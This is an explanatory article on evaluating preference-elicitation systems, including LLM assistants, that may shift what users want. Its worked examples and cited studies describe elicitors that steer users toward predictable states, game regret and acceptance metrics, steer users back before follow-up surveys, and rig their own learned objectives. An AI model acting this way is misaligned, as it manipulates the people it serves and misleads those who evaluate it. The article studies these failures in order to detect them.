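# Evaluating preference elicitation when the system can change what users want

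## How preference elicitation works and how it can change the user

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to work out what they want, so that another person or a machine can recommend or choose for them. Decision analysts and market researchers have long done this with interviews and questionnaires. Recommender systems began doing it later, and much of it now happens in chat. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to book a flight to London. The request leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether the user minds layovers, so the assistant has to guess or ask.

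An *elicitor* is a system that asks a person questions, infers their preferences from the answers, and makes recommendations or acts based on those preferences. A person's *preference state*, θₜ, is what they want at time t, and θ₀ is their state before the first question. A preference state assigns each option a utility, which is a number for how good the option is by that person's own standards. Standard models assume that θ stays fixed while the elicitor measures it. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) explicitly assume that users' preferences over items do not change in an idealised recommender, but say that this assumption fails in practice.

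When a user's preference state θ can change, an elicitor can satisfy the user in two ways. It can find out what the user wants and supply it, or it can change what the user wants into something easier to predict or supply. *Steering* means changing a person's preference state in a direction that raises the elicitor's score. Satisfaction ratings, acceptance rates and prediction accuracy can rise either way, so they are poor evidence of which method a system used.

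### The elicitation loop

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the Bayesian form of the elicitation loop, in which the elicitor keeps a probability for each thing the user might want. An invented example with two flights shows its parts.

1. **Options.** The traveller can take an expensive direct flight or a cheap one with a stop.
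2. **Utility function.** In Vendrov and colleagues' model each option is a list of attributes and its utility is a weighted sum of them, so learning someone's preferences means learning the weights. Here, suppose travellers come in only two kinds. A hurried one gets 10 from the direct flight and 4 from the stopover. A thrifty one gets 2 and 8.
3. **Prior.** Past customers suggest that 60% of travellers are hurried.
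4. **Question.** "Would you pay £80 more to save three hours?"
5. **Answer.** The elicitor needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer for each preference state. Suppose 90% of hurried travellers say yes and 90% of thrifty ones say no.
6. **Posterior.** Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the answer in that state, then rescales. After a yes, the weights are 0.54 for hurried and 0.04 for thrifty, so the elicitor is 93% sure of a hurried traveller. After a no it is 86% sure of a thrifty one.
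7. **Recommendation.** The elicitor picks the option with the highest expected utility under the posterior, or goes back to step 4 and asks something else.

### Choosing the next question

Without asking anything, the elicitor would recommend the direct flight, whose expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, against 5.6 for the stopover. If it asks first, it can recommend the direct flight after a yes and the stopover after a no. The yes branch then contributes 0.54 × 10 + 0.04 × 2 = 5.48 and the no branch 0.06 × 4 + 0.36 × 8 = 3.12, which makes 8.6 in all. The question is worth the difference, 1.8. This is its *expected value of information* (EVOI):

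EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · maxₓ EU(x | r) − maxₓ EU(x)

Here q is the question, r is a possible answer, x is an option, and EU is expected utility under the elicitor's current beliefs or, where r appears, under its beliefs after that answer. The elicitor computes this value for every candidate question and asks the one with the highest. Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty per question for the user's time, and their system stops when no question has a positive net value. The value of a question depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. In their experiments, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal, and their system kept asking about the diagnosis after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped.

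A question with no bearing on the choice has an EVOI of zero. If the airline assigns seats at the gate, learning whether the traveller likes window seats may resolve much uncertainty without improving the recommendation. A rival criterion, *expected information gain*, would still rank the seat question highly because it measures only the expected fall in the elicitor's uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses expected information gain to pick which pair of items to show a user next, and *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) presents it alongside EVOI as one of several options. Vendrov and colleagues prefer EVOI, arguing that often only a small part of what an elicitor could learn affects the recommendation.

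EVOI can also miss useful questions when the elicitor looks only one question ahead. Two questions may be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone, and *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) points out that the one-step calculation will never find such a pair.

### The loop in a language-model assistant

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that builds the loop out of calls to a language model. When a user asks something ambiguous, the model writes five guesses at what the user means, instead of relying on a fixed list of preference states. It then scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores to add up to one and uses the weighted list as the posterior.

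Next, the model drafts five clarifying questions. For each question, REVOIR simulates the user's reply under each of the five guesses, updates its beliefs accordingly, and drafts and scores the answer it would then give. The value of asking a question is its average score minus a penalty for messages that exceed a word budget. REVOIR asks only if this value is higher than the value of answering immediately. It asks less in settings where the user can correct a wrong answer afterwards, because a correction also provides information.

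On a household-planning benchmark where simulated users have hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences when it had example users to draw on. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version of REVOIR that optimizes information gain on ambiguous factual questions. With a small model, this version asked up to nine questions per conversation and was slightly less accurate than the standard version, which asked fewer than six. They show that EVOI reduces to information gain when the goal is the elicitor's own certainty rather than the user's benefit.

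The proof that a question never hurts, on average, relies on the assumption by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues that questions "change only information", so that each option is worth as much to the user after the question as before it. If a question changes how much the user values an option, the guarantee no longer holds. The question may then leave the user worse off by the preferences they started with, and the formula doesn't account for that harm.

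### Why asking can alter the answer

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no finished preference until someone asks, and then form a *constructed preference* from the options and trade-offs in front of them. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the odds were the same. Stated preferences also depend on whether the researcher asks people to choose between options, rate them or price them. In a *preference reversal*, for example, someone picks a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet names a higher price for the large one. Survey researchers find similar effects from the wording and order of questions. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review this evidence in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that elicitation is "itself an intervention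 in preference formation".

In the flight example, "Would you pay £80 more to save three hours?" and "Would you sit through a three-hour stop to keep £80?" describe the same trade, but a traveller with no settled view might say yes to both. The response model doesn't allow for such travellers, so the elicitor assigns a 93% probability to the traveller being hurried if it uses the first wording, and about the same probability to their being thrifty if it uses the second.

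That could be measurement error alone, with θ unchanged. The more serious concern is that answering is a small act of choice, and choices can change preferences. After choosing, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Many people who ask an assistant for help in deciding presumably have weak or uncertain preferences.

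An elicitor controls a good deal of what the user reacts to:

- **Order.** Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, train a model to start broad and narrow down, with film genres before directors.
- **Answer format.** Dong and colleagues restrict their system to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, because it could not otherwise enumerate the answers. A prompt in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) tells the model to offer set levels, such as a scale from 1 to 5, to make questions easy to answer. A user whose view fits none of the levels has to pick one anyway or decline.
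- **Options on display.** Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, gave 16 writers an interface that found ways in which a draft could vary and turned them into sliders. The writers valued the sliders, but 15 of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. Some seem to have recognised a wish that they already had in vague form. Others found a handle that they could not have named before. Self-reports from 16 people cannot settle how much of this was discovery and how much was construction.

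An elicitor cannot avoid making these choices, since every question has a wording and a place in the order, and none of the choices is sinister. *Beyond expert users* (2026) even argues that agents should help users construct preferences as well as elicit them.

There is less direct evidence on conversational AI than in the older psychology research. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after, they stated whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. The paper reports that AI support shifts preferences even when people have not chosen it. Four weeks of daily conversation is much more exposure than two questions about a flight, so the result shows that such shifts occur but is weak evidence about the effect of a short elicitation.

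In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to the elicitation loop. Half of their 180 participants answered two clarifying questions before an assistant gave its recommendation, and half got the recommendation directly. Two-thirds of the recommendations broke a requirement stated in the participant's instructions. Participants who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had touched on. The experiment did not measure preference change, and some of the extra satisfaction may be justified, since the answers did shape the recommendations. But the results give evaluators a reason to distrust acceptance as a measure of how well a recommendation fits the user,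 whether or not the system steers the user's preferences.

### The incentive towards predictable states

In the two-flight example, the operator might score the elicitor by how much travellers value their recommended flight at the end. A hurried traveller on the direct flight would score 10 and a thrifty one on the stopover would score 8. An elicitor that identifies everyone correctly and changes nobody's preferences averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. An elicitor that turns every thrifty traveller into a hurried one averages 10, and no longer needs to tell the two types apart. But under their original preferences, the converted travellers get a flight worth 2 when they could have had one worth 8.

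Scoring the system on its forecasts creates the same incentive. When travellers are split 60/40 between two states, the uncertainty about a new traveller is about 0.97 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). When all travellers end up in one state, the uncertainty is zero.

An elicitor generally has an incentive to steer the user when its score depends on the user's final state, its behaviour affects that state, and it can move the user to a state that is easier to forecast or satisfy than the present one. If the move also adds more to the score than it takes away, the best policy that steers will outscore the best policy that only learns. A *predictable state* is one in which the person's answers and choices are easy to forecast. It need not be easy to satisfy. For example, someone who always wants the one item that is out of stock is predictable but hard to satisfy. So a system scored on forecasts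 and a system scored on satisfaction may push the same user in different directions. Comparing a rating of 10 in one state with an 8 in another also assumes a common scale, which is philosophically doubtful. Star ratings impose such a scale anyway, and the system optimises those ratings.

A developer may try two wordings of a question and keep the one that earns better ratings. If that wording did better because it tipped undecided travellers towards the flight that rates higher, the developer has selected for steering without knowing it. Reinforcement learning on user feedback can make the same kind of selection over far more variations. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preference change an "externality" of systems that change behaviour. On their account, commercial recommenders are optimised for clicks, purchases and time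 spent, and behaviour and preference each cause the other, which can create a runaway feedback loop. Their account covers the side effect in general. The further claim that it favours predictable or easily satisfied states is an inference from how the system is scored, and the strength of this tendency in a given product depends on how much its questions change people's preferences.

A planner such as REVOIR is partly protected against steering users, because it treats θ as fixed and so gives a question no credit for changing it. That protection ends if someone later tunes its prompts or its question generator on ratings from real users. The usual tests would not detect the steering, because their simulated users have no preferences that a question could shift. Montazeralghaem and colleagues evaluate their questioner on a simulated user that answers from a complete written profile or says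 "I don't know". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise give their simulated users a fixed intent. Steering can appear only in tests with people, or with simulators whose preferences can change.

Four metrics are available for such tests. *Regret against the final inferred utility* is the utility of the best available option minus that of the recommended one, both calculated using the utility function that the elicitor or evaluator infers for the user at the end of the interaction. *Posterior concentration* is how narrowly the elicitor's beliefs about the user are distributed after the user answers its questions, usually measured by entropy in bits. *Delayed endorsement* is the approval the user expresses when asked about the outcome some time after the interaction. *Comparison with a control group* measures the difference between the users' preferences and outcomes and those of similar people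 randomly assigned not to interact with the elicitor.

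## Setting up the test: a baseline, a definition of steering and a worked example

Before using any of the four metrics, an evaluator has to decide what would have happened to the user without the elicitor. People change their minds unprompted. A traveller who wanted the direct flight on Monday may want the cheaper one on Friday because their rent went up. So if a user's preference has changed after a conversation with an elicitor, the elicitor may not have caused the change. The *baseline* is the condition the evaluator compares against to decide whether to attribute a change to the elicitor.

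### Influence as a difference from a baseline

Carroll, Foote and colleagues make this precise in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, the user's preference state θ is part of the world that the system acts on, alongside ordinary facts such as which flights have seats. At each step the system takes an action, which may change both the facts and θ. A *policy*, π, is the system's rule for choosing actions. Because the user's reactions are partly random, a policy determines the probability of each possible *trajectory*, which is a sequence of preference states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to the last step.

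Carroll and colleagues assume that there is also an *inaction policy*, π₀, under which the system does nothing. Three definitions follow:

1. The *natural evolution* of the user's preferences is the distribution of trajectories under inaction, P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).
2. A policy π *influences* the user if P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).
3. A way of scoring the system creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy with the highest expected score influences the user.

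The word "every" matters in the third definition because if even one top-scoring policy leaves preferences on their natural course, the developer could get the full score without influencing anyone.

In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates this content at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same content at 100, but he reverts if the system then leaves him alone. Suppose the system's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, exposing him each time scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

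Influence in this sense is broader than steering. If a system were scored only on how randomly it behaved, and random content happened to shift people's tastes, it would have an incentive for influence even though the shift would not raise its score. To show steering, an evaluator needs both a departure from the baseline and evidence that the elicitor scores better with users in their new state, but does not need to prove intention.

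The second definition gives only a yes or a no, and a tiny difference is enough for a yes. Kanwal and Tran turn it into a quantity, the distance d between the expected preference states under the two policies at time t:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

They propose limiting both the sum of these distances over the whole interaction, to catch slow changes, and the distance at any single step, to catch sudden ones. Both limits apply to averages, so if an evaluator pools many users and half shift one way while half shift the other, the average may not change.

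Researchers who study side effects, the unplanned changes that an AI agent makes to its surroundings, have long disagreed about which baseline to use. The simplest is the starting state, which for an elicitor is θ₀. But as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out, this would penalize an agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. An inaction baseline avoids this problem by using what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) refines this for environments with randomness by comparing the whole distribution of outcomes with and without the agent at the same moment.

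*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows in simulation how much the choice of baseline can matter. It used a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in for having no recommender. Under it, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out but drifted to one side. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement concentrated them at a single point on the other side. An evaluator who used starting preferences as the baseline would have attributed influence even to the random recommender, and would have missed that the trained one had also reversed a natural drift.

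Inaction baselines have their own weakness. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes *offsetting*, in which an agent collects its reward and then undoes the results of its work to return close to the baseline. Similarly, an elicitor could steer a user until the sale and then steer them back before the follow-up survey. Comparing final states would not reveal this steering, which is a good reason to define influence over whole trajectories.

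### Riggable and influenceable learning

The definitions so far concern what happens to the user. An evaluator can also examine the *learning process*, the rule the elicitor uses to infer what the user wants from everything it has done and observed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) identifies two ways such a rule can go wrong and illustrates them with a child choosing between two careers.

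The child will ask one parent, "Should I be a banker or a doctor?", and adopt whichever goal that parent names. The only decision is which parent to ask. Banking is the easier goal, so the child will score 10 with the banker's goal and 1 with the doctor's. Each parent may be disposed to say "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible worlds.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct conclusion depends only on which world the learner is in, so that its actions can do no more than reveal the world. Formally, there must be a fixed probability P(R | μ) for each goal R in each world μ such that, after any complete history h of actions and observations,

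P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if the learner cannot shift its expected conclusion. Write e(h) for the average of the possible goals after history h, weighted by their probabilities. Then

Σₕ P(h | π) · e(h)

must be the same for every policy π, and this must hold from every point in the interaction onwards as well as from the start. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but the reverse can fail. The same child with the same rule falls into different classes depending on what the parents would say.

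Suppose first that the parents always agree, and that they are equally likely to be a pair who would both say "banker" or a pair who would both say "doctor". The right career is then a fact about the family that asking either parent reveals, so the process is uninfluenceable.

If all four worlds are equally likely, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that the correct goal is banking after asking the mother, or medicine after asking the father. No fixed fact about that world can make both conclusions correct, so the choice of parent has helped to produce the answer.

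In the third case, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can therefore choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies whichever goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Taking the penalty achieves nothing by the standards of either career, and the child takes it only to get the easier goal.

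An unriggable process can't go wrong in quite that way, but it is not safe either. In one example, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will give it either the white pieces and a reward for a white win, or the black pieces and a reward for a black win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards without swapping the pieces. Either way, it has a 50% chance of getting the reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and tries to lose, which is the opposite of what the designers intended.

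Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid. Money, worth 10 under the banker's goal, lay one square north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's, lay one square south. The father stood one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent gave each goal a probability of one half until it asked a parent, then adopted the first answer it got. A second agent's target was whatever the mother would say, which it could not affect. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct for both agents.

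| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Standard agent, by its own conclusion | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Fixed-target agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother, then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

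The middle row is the most awkward for an evaluator. The agent could have worked out that either parent would say "doctor", but it avoided asking because leaving the question open let it count half the value of the money. Judged by its own conclusion about the goal, it did over five times as well as the fixed-target agent, but by the correct goal it achieved nothing and incurred the penalty for moving. In the last row, it again scores higher than the fixed-target agent by its own measure, though its real performance is about half as good.

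The fixed target comes from a general repair, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If an agent must pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot affect its instructions. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour's time, the agent can write its own. In a third version, the goal is what somebody *would have* written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there. The definition of influence uses the same counterfactual, under the name "inaction policy". The repair is hard to use in a live elicitor, since Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

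### One hundred users and four elicitors

The following invented example applies these definitions and provides the same facts for all four metrics. Of 100 users, 60 prefer option A and 40 prefer option B. A recommendation that matches the user's preference is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth 0. Without an elicitor, nobody's preference would change, so each user's baseline state is their starting state and the baseline remains 60 A-users and 40 B-users throughout.

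The elicitor asks each user one question, "A or B?" A B-user answers truly 90% of the time and an A-user 70% of the time, perhaps because A is an unfamiliar product whose fans often fail to recognise it from the description. The uncertainty about the answer is 0.47 bits for a B-user and 0.88 bits for an A-user, so B is the predictable state. A match is worth 1 in either state, so both types of user are equally easy to satisfy once the elicitor has identified them. Turning an A-user into a B-user can therefore raise the number of matches only by making the user's preference easier to identify.

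The elicitor has accurate figures for the shares of A-users and B-users in the group at the time of the question. It uses Bayes' rule to combine these shares with the user's answer, then recommends the option the user is more likely to prefer. Among the original users, 42 of the 60 A-users say "A" and 18 say "B", while 36 of the 40 B-users say "B" and 4 say "A". An "A" answer therefore comes from an A-user with probability 42/46, or 91%, and a "B" answer comes from a B-user with probability 36/54, or 67%.

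Four elicitors work with these users:

- **Neutral.** It asks the question and changes nobody.
- **Steering.** Before asking, it praises B and buries A until 80% of the A-users, 48 people, have become B-users.
- **Sorting.** It divides the users into a group of 60 and a group of 40 by some trait unrelated to the choice, such as birthday. Each group is 60% A at first. It then makes everyone in the larger group an A-user and everyone in the smaller group a B-user.
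- **Informing.** It changes the same 48 people as the steering elicitor, but does so by telling them something true and relevant, for instance that A is not refundable.

The sorting elicitor also changes 48 people. The larger group starts with 36 A-users and 24 B-users, so 24 people switch to A. The smaller group starts with 24 A-users and 16 B-users, so 24 people switch to B.

| Elicitor | A stays A | A becomes B | B becomes A | B stays B | Final A-users | Final B-users |
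|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Steering | 12 | 48 | 0 | 40 | 12 | 88 |
| Sorting | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 60 | 40 |
| Informing | 12 | 48 | 0 | 40 | 12 | 88 |

Only the neutral row is identical to the baseline, so every elicitor except the neutral one has influence in the sense of Carroll and colleagues. The steering elicitor's learning process is also riggable. After the question, the neutral elicitor gives A a probability of 60%, averaged over users. The steering elicitor gives it 12%, and the steering elicitor's own actions caused the drop.

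The sorting elicitor is harder to detect. Its final totals and average conclusion, 60% A, are the same as the neutral elicitor's. An evaluator who pools all the users and checks only the average would class its learning process as unriggable. The chess agent is in roughly the same position, since its swap leaves the odds at 50:50. Kanwal and Tran's distance, computed on the pooled users, is also zero. Either test detects the steering if the evaluator applies it to each group, because one group goes from 60% A to 100% and the other from 60% to none. But the evaluator must then know which trait the elicitor used to divide people. Following individuals from start to finish avoids this problem, because it shows that 48 people changed without needing to group them. A commercial recommender that nudges two customer segments towards two product lines would have much the same effect.

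Published models tend to follow either a single user or a population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) distinguishes the work of Carroll and colleagues, which follows a single user, from its own analysis of populations. The sorting elicitor shows why an evaluator with only population figures should worry. The same paper cites Krueger and colleagues' argument that agents trained to predict users' behaviour may shift that behaviour in unforeseen ways. This lends some support to the assumption that an elicitor might favour B-users because they are predictable.

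The informing and steering elicitors are indistinguishable in the table. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and on the couch, and rates a nudge from her AI personal trainer at −100. Once nudged, she is energetic and rates further nudges at 100. The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people who object to converting Bob would be happy to see Diana exercise. Any formula that takes only these numbers as input must give the same result for both cases.

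Because θ is defined as the state that fixes a utility for every option, the informing elicitor has changed people's preferences as well as their beliefs about A. A traveller who learns that a ticket is not refundable, for example, now values that ticket less. Some would say that only the beliefs have changed. Carroll and colleagues think it reasonable not to count a pure change of belief as a change in what someone wants, but they leave the question open in their framework because the usual methods for learning preferences can't separate the two. For the worked example, it is simplest to record all 48 changes as influence and keep a separate record of what the elicitor told each user, which is needed to tell the two elicitors apart later.

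### What to fix before measuring

The true preferences are known in the invented example, but a real evaluator has only users' answers and choices. The evaluator has to decide four things before elicitation begins.

The evaluator needs a fixed list of options with fixed descriptions, and must present them to users the same way each time. If an elicitor drops A from the menu or adds a third option, people's choices may change even though their preferences haven't. When θ can't be observed, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people make in a fixed decision context. The method of measurement must also stay the same. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method outputs for that person at that time. Under such a definition, switching from star ratings to pairwise choices halfway through a study could by itself make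 preferences appear to change.

The test involves two time horizons that are easy to confuse. The training horizon is how far ahead the elicitor's training counts rewards, and the evaluation horizon is when the evaluator looks. A longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives a conversion that initially lowers reward more time to make up the loss, as it did for Bob at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general form of this result for simple cases with two preference states and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the conversion than under any policy that avoids it, conversion is the best policy for some sufficiently long training horizon.

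A short horizon does not guarantee safety. In another of their examples, clickbait gets the next click but leaves readers disillusioned, so a system that optimises one step ahead always serves it, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. The evaluator should therefore find out how the elicitor was trained and choose measurement dates late enough for both the gains and the costs to appear. Several dates are better than one, because effects can offset each other at any single date.

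A baseline of "doing nothing" is hard to specify in practice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that an agent escapes any penalty for damage that would also occur if it did nothing. For an agent on a road, following the road would be a better default, though such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. Even in the toy clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what counted as inaction. They chose ordinary news and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran think that minimal intervention suits some contexts, but that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. An evaluator who picks among such baselines after seeing the results can make almost any elicitor look harmless, so the choice belongs in the written plan. In practice, a randomised control group usually supplies the comparison.

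The standard agent on the grid looked best when it was judged by its own conclusion. An elicitor that keeps the only record of what users wanted has a similar advantage, because its record of θ₀ consists of answers to questions it chose and worded. Someone other than the elicitor's developer should therefore ask users about the options beforehand and keep the answers where the elicitor can't access them, like the envelope from an hour ago. That person also needs the conversation logs, to see what the elicitor told people, and records for individual users, because the sorting elicitor would pass a test based on totals. The early survey may itself make a vague preference firmer. Giving the control group the same survey exposes both groups to that effect, although the comparison still can't show how people would have behaved if nobody had asked.

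## Measuring regret: which version of the user's preferences to judge by

Regret is what a user loses by getting the recommended option instead of the best one on offer. Write u(x; θ) for the utility of option x to a person in preference state θ. The regret of recommending x is then

Regret(x; θ) = max_y u(y; θ) − u(x; θ)

where y ranges over all the available options. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when nothing on offer beats the recommendation. In the flight example, a thrifty traveller who gets the direct flight has a regret of 8 − 2 = 6. Evaluators usually average regret over users. When a system makes many recommendations in a row, they often add it up over the rounds and report *cumulative regret*.

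The formula requires a θ but doesn't specify which one. The choice makes no difference when a user's preferences stay the same, but if an elicitor may have changed them, the choice can reverse the ranking of the systems under test.

### Minimax regret

An elicitor that has asked only a few questions does not know θ, so it cannot compute regret, but it can compute a bound. It keeps the set U of all utility functions that are consistent with the answers so far. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, then define three quantities:

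1. The *pairwise regret* of choosing x instead of y is the most the user could lose by it: R(x, y) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)].
2. The *maximum regret* of x is its pairwise regret against the worst rival: MR(x) = max_y R(x, y).
3. *Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret that any option offers: MMR = min_x MR(x). The elicitor recommends the option that attains it.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the worst case in terms of an adversary who can choose the user's utility function from the set.

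Suppose the airline in the flight example adds a third flight, with a short stop, worth 7 to a hurried traveller and 6 to a thrifty one. Before any question, U contains both kinds of traveller. The direct flight has a regret of 6 if the traveller is thrifty, and the long stopover has a regret of 6 if the traveller is hurried. The short stop has a regret of at most 3, so minimax regret picks it, although neither kind of traveller likes it best. An elicitor that maximises expected utility with a prior of 60% hurried travellers would still pick the direct flight, by 6.8 to 6.6. Minimax regret uses no probabilities, which makes it attractive when there are no past customers to learn from.

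Minimax regret also provides a stopping rule. In *RIGA* (2023), the elicitor keeps asking questions until it falls below a chosen tolerance. If it reaches zero, the recommended option is optimal for that person. Braziunas and Boutilier tried six questioning strategies on a simulated car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. Five of the six cut minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Each test simulated 20 users by drawing utility values at random. Their paper leaves experiments with people, including the effects of framing and question order, for later.

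The guarantee covers only the utility functions that fit the answers. A traveller who misreads a question may remove their own preferences from U, and the bound then no longer applies to them. A change of mind halfway through has a similar effect, because U then combines constraints from before and after the change and may contain no function that the traveller ever held. If the elicitor changes the traveller's preferences before the first question, the answers don't reveal it, because they still agree with one another. Minimax regret can fall to zero, but it limits the traveller's regret only as measured by their new preferences.

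### Where the utility function comes from

In a simulation, the researcher writes the user's utility function and hides it from the elicitor, so regret can be calculated exactly. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) is a typical case. Each simulated user has true weights for the features of an explanation, drawn at random from 0.01 to 100, so that some features matter far more than others. The simulated user compares pairs of explanations by those weights, is sometimes indifferent, and picks wrongly 10% of the time. The study reports average relative regret, measured against the true weights, which never change.

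*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which matches users to language models, reports cumulative regret. In the part of its analysis that assumes a fixed objective, a user's plain-language comments lower the bound on regret if they are informative and raise it by a limited amount if they are misleading. With a fixed utility function, the user's initial and final preferences are the same, so neither the cumulative regret nor the bound can show whether the system steered the user.

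*From Weights to Words* (2026) instead reports accuracy, measured by how well the fitted model predicts choices that were not used to fit it. It supplements its experiments on people with simulated participants who have a known preference vector. The accuracy measure works for people too, since it needs only their choices, but the score would also rise if the elicitor made users more predictable.

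The shopping benchmark in *Beyond expert users* comes closest to a test with changing preferences. A simulated clothes shopper starts aware of about 4 of the 37 features that matter to them. The shopper becomes aware of more when the agent asks about them, shows examples or explains them. At the end, the shopper chooses among five recommendations using only the features they know by then. The shopper and agent score a point if the choice is a fixed target item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3% accuracy when it received the full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% after five turns of conversation.

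If the benchmark judged the choice by the shopper's final preferences, an agent could do well without teaching the shopper anything, because a shopper who knows only about price and size is content with anything of the right price and size. The fixed target prevents this, but the designers could set one only because they invented the shopper. The shopper's preferences also never reverse as they grow, so an agent in this benchmark can't talk the shopper out of a preference.

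Real users' true weights can't be observed, so the evaluator must infer a utility function from their answers, ratings and clicks. Measuring regret against the elicitor's own estimate is useless, because an elicitor that recommends the best option under that estimate will have zero regret however wrong the estimate is. The evaluator therefore needs a separate estimate, inferred from separate data.

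Even when regret is measured correctly, an elicitor can achieve zero regret without learning anything about the user's preferences. If one flight is both the cheapest and the fastest, recommending it gives zero regret whether the traveller wants to save money or time. This matters for the method in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which has to recover each stakeholder's utility vector so that the vector can be reused when the available policies change. A regret bound for one set of policies does not generally apply to another.

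To fix this, the paper measures regret over every possible direction of preference instead of over the current menu. Let u be the true utility vector and û the estimate, both of length 1, and let the options be all such vectors. The best option for this person is u itself, worth 1, while the estimate favours û, which is worth u · û to them. The regret is 1 − u · û, which equals half the squared distance between u and û. So if regret is at most ε²/2, the estimate lies within ε of the truth. An evaluator of a real product can do a cruder version of this by scoring the elicitor's inferred preferences on a second menu that the elicitor did not have during the conversation.

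### Two ways to reach zero regret

If an elicitor moves the user into a state where its recommendation is the best option, regret measured by the final inferred utility is zero, whatever the recommendation. Let θ_H be the user's state after H steps. If the elicitor brings about a θ_H in which x beats every alternative, then max_y u(y; θ_H) = u(x; θ_H), so the regret is zero. The elicitor could pick x before meeting the user, perhaps for its profit margin. The final inferred utility has this weakness although it seems a natural yardstick for real users, since it draws on everything they said.

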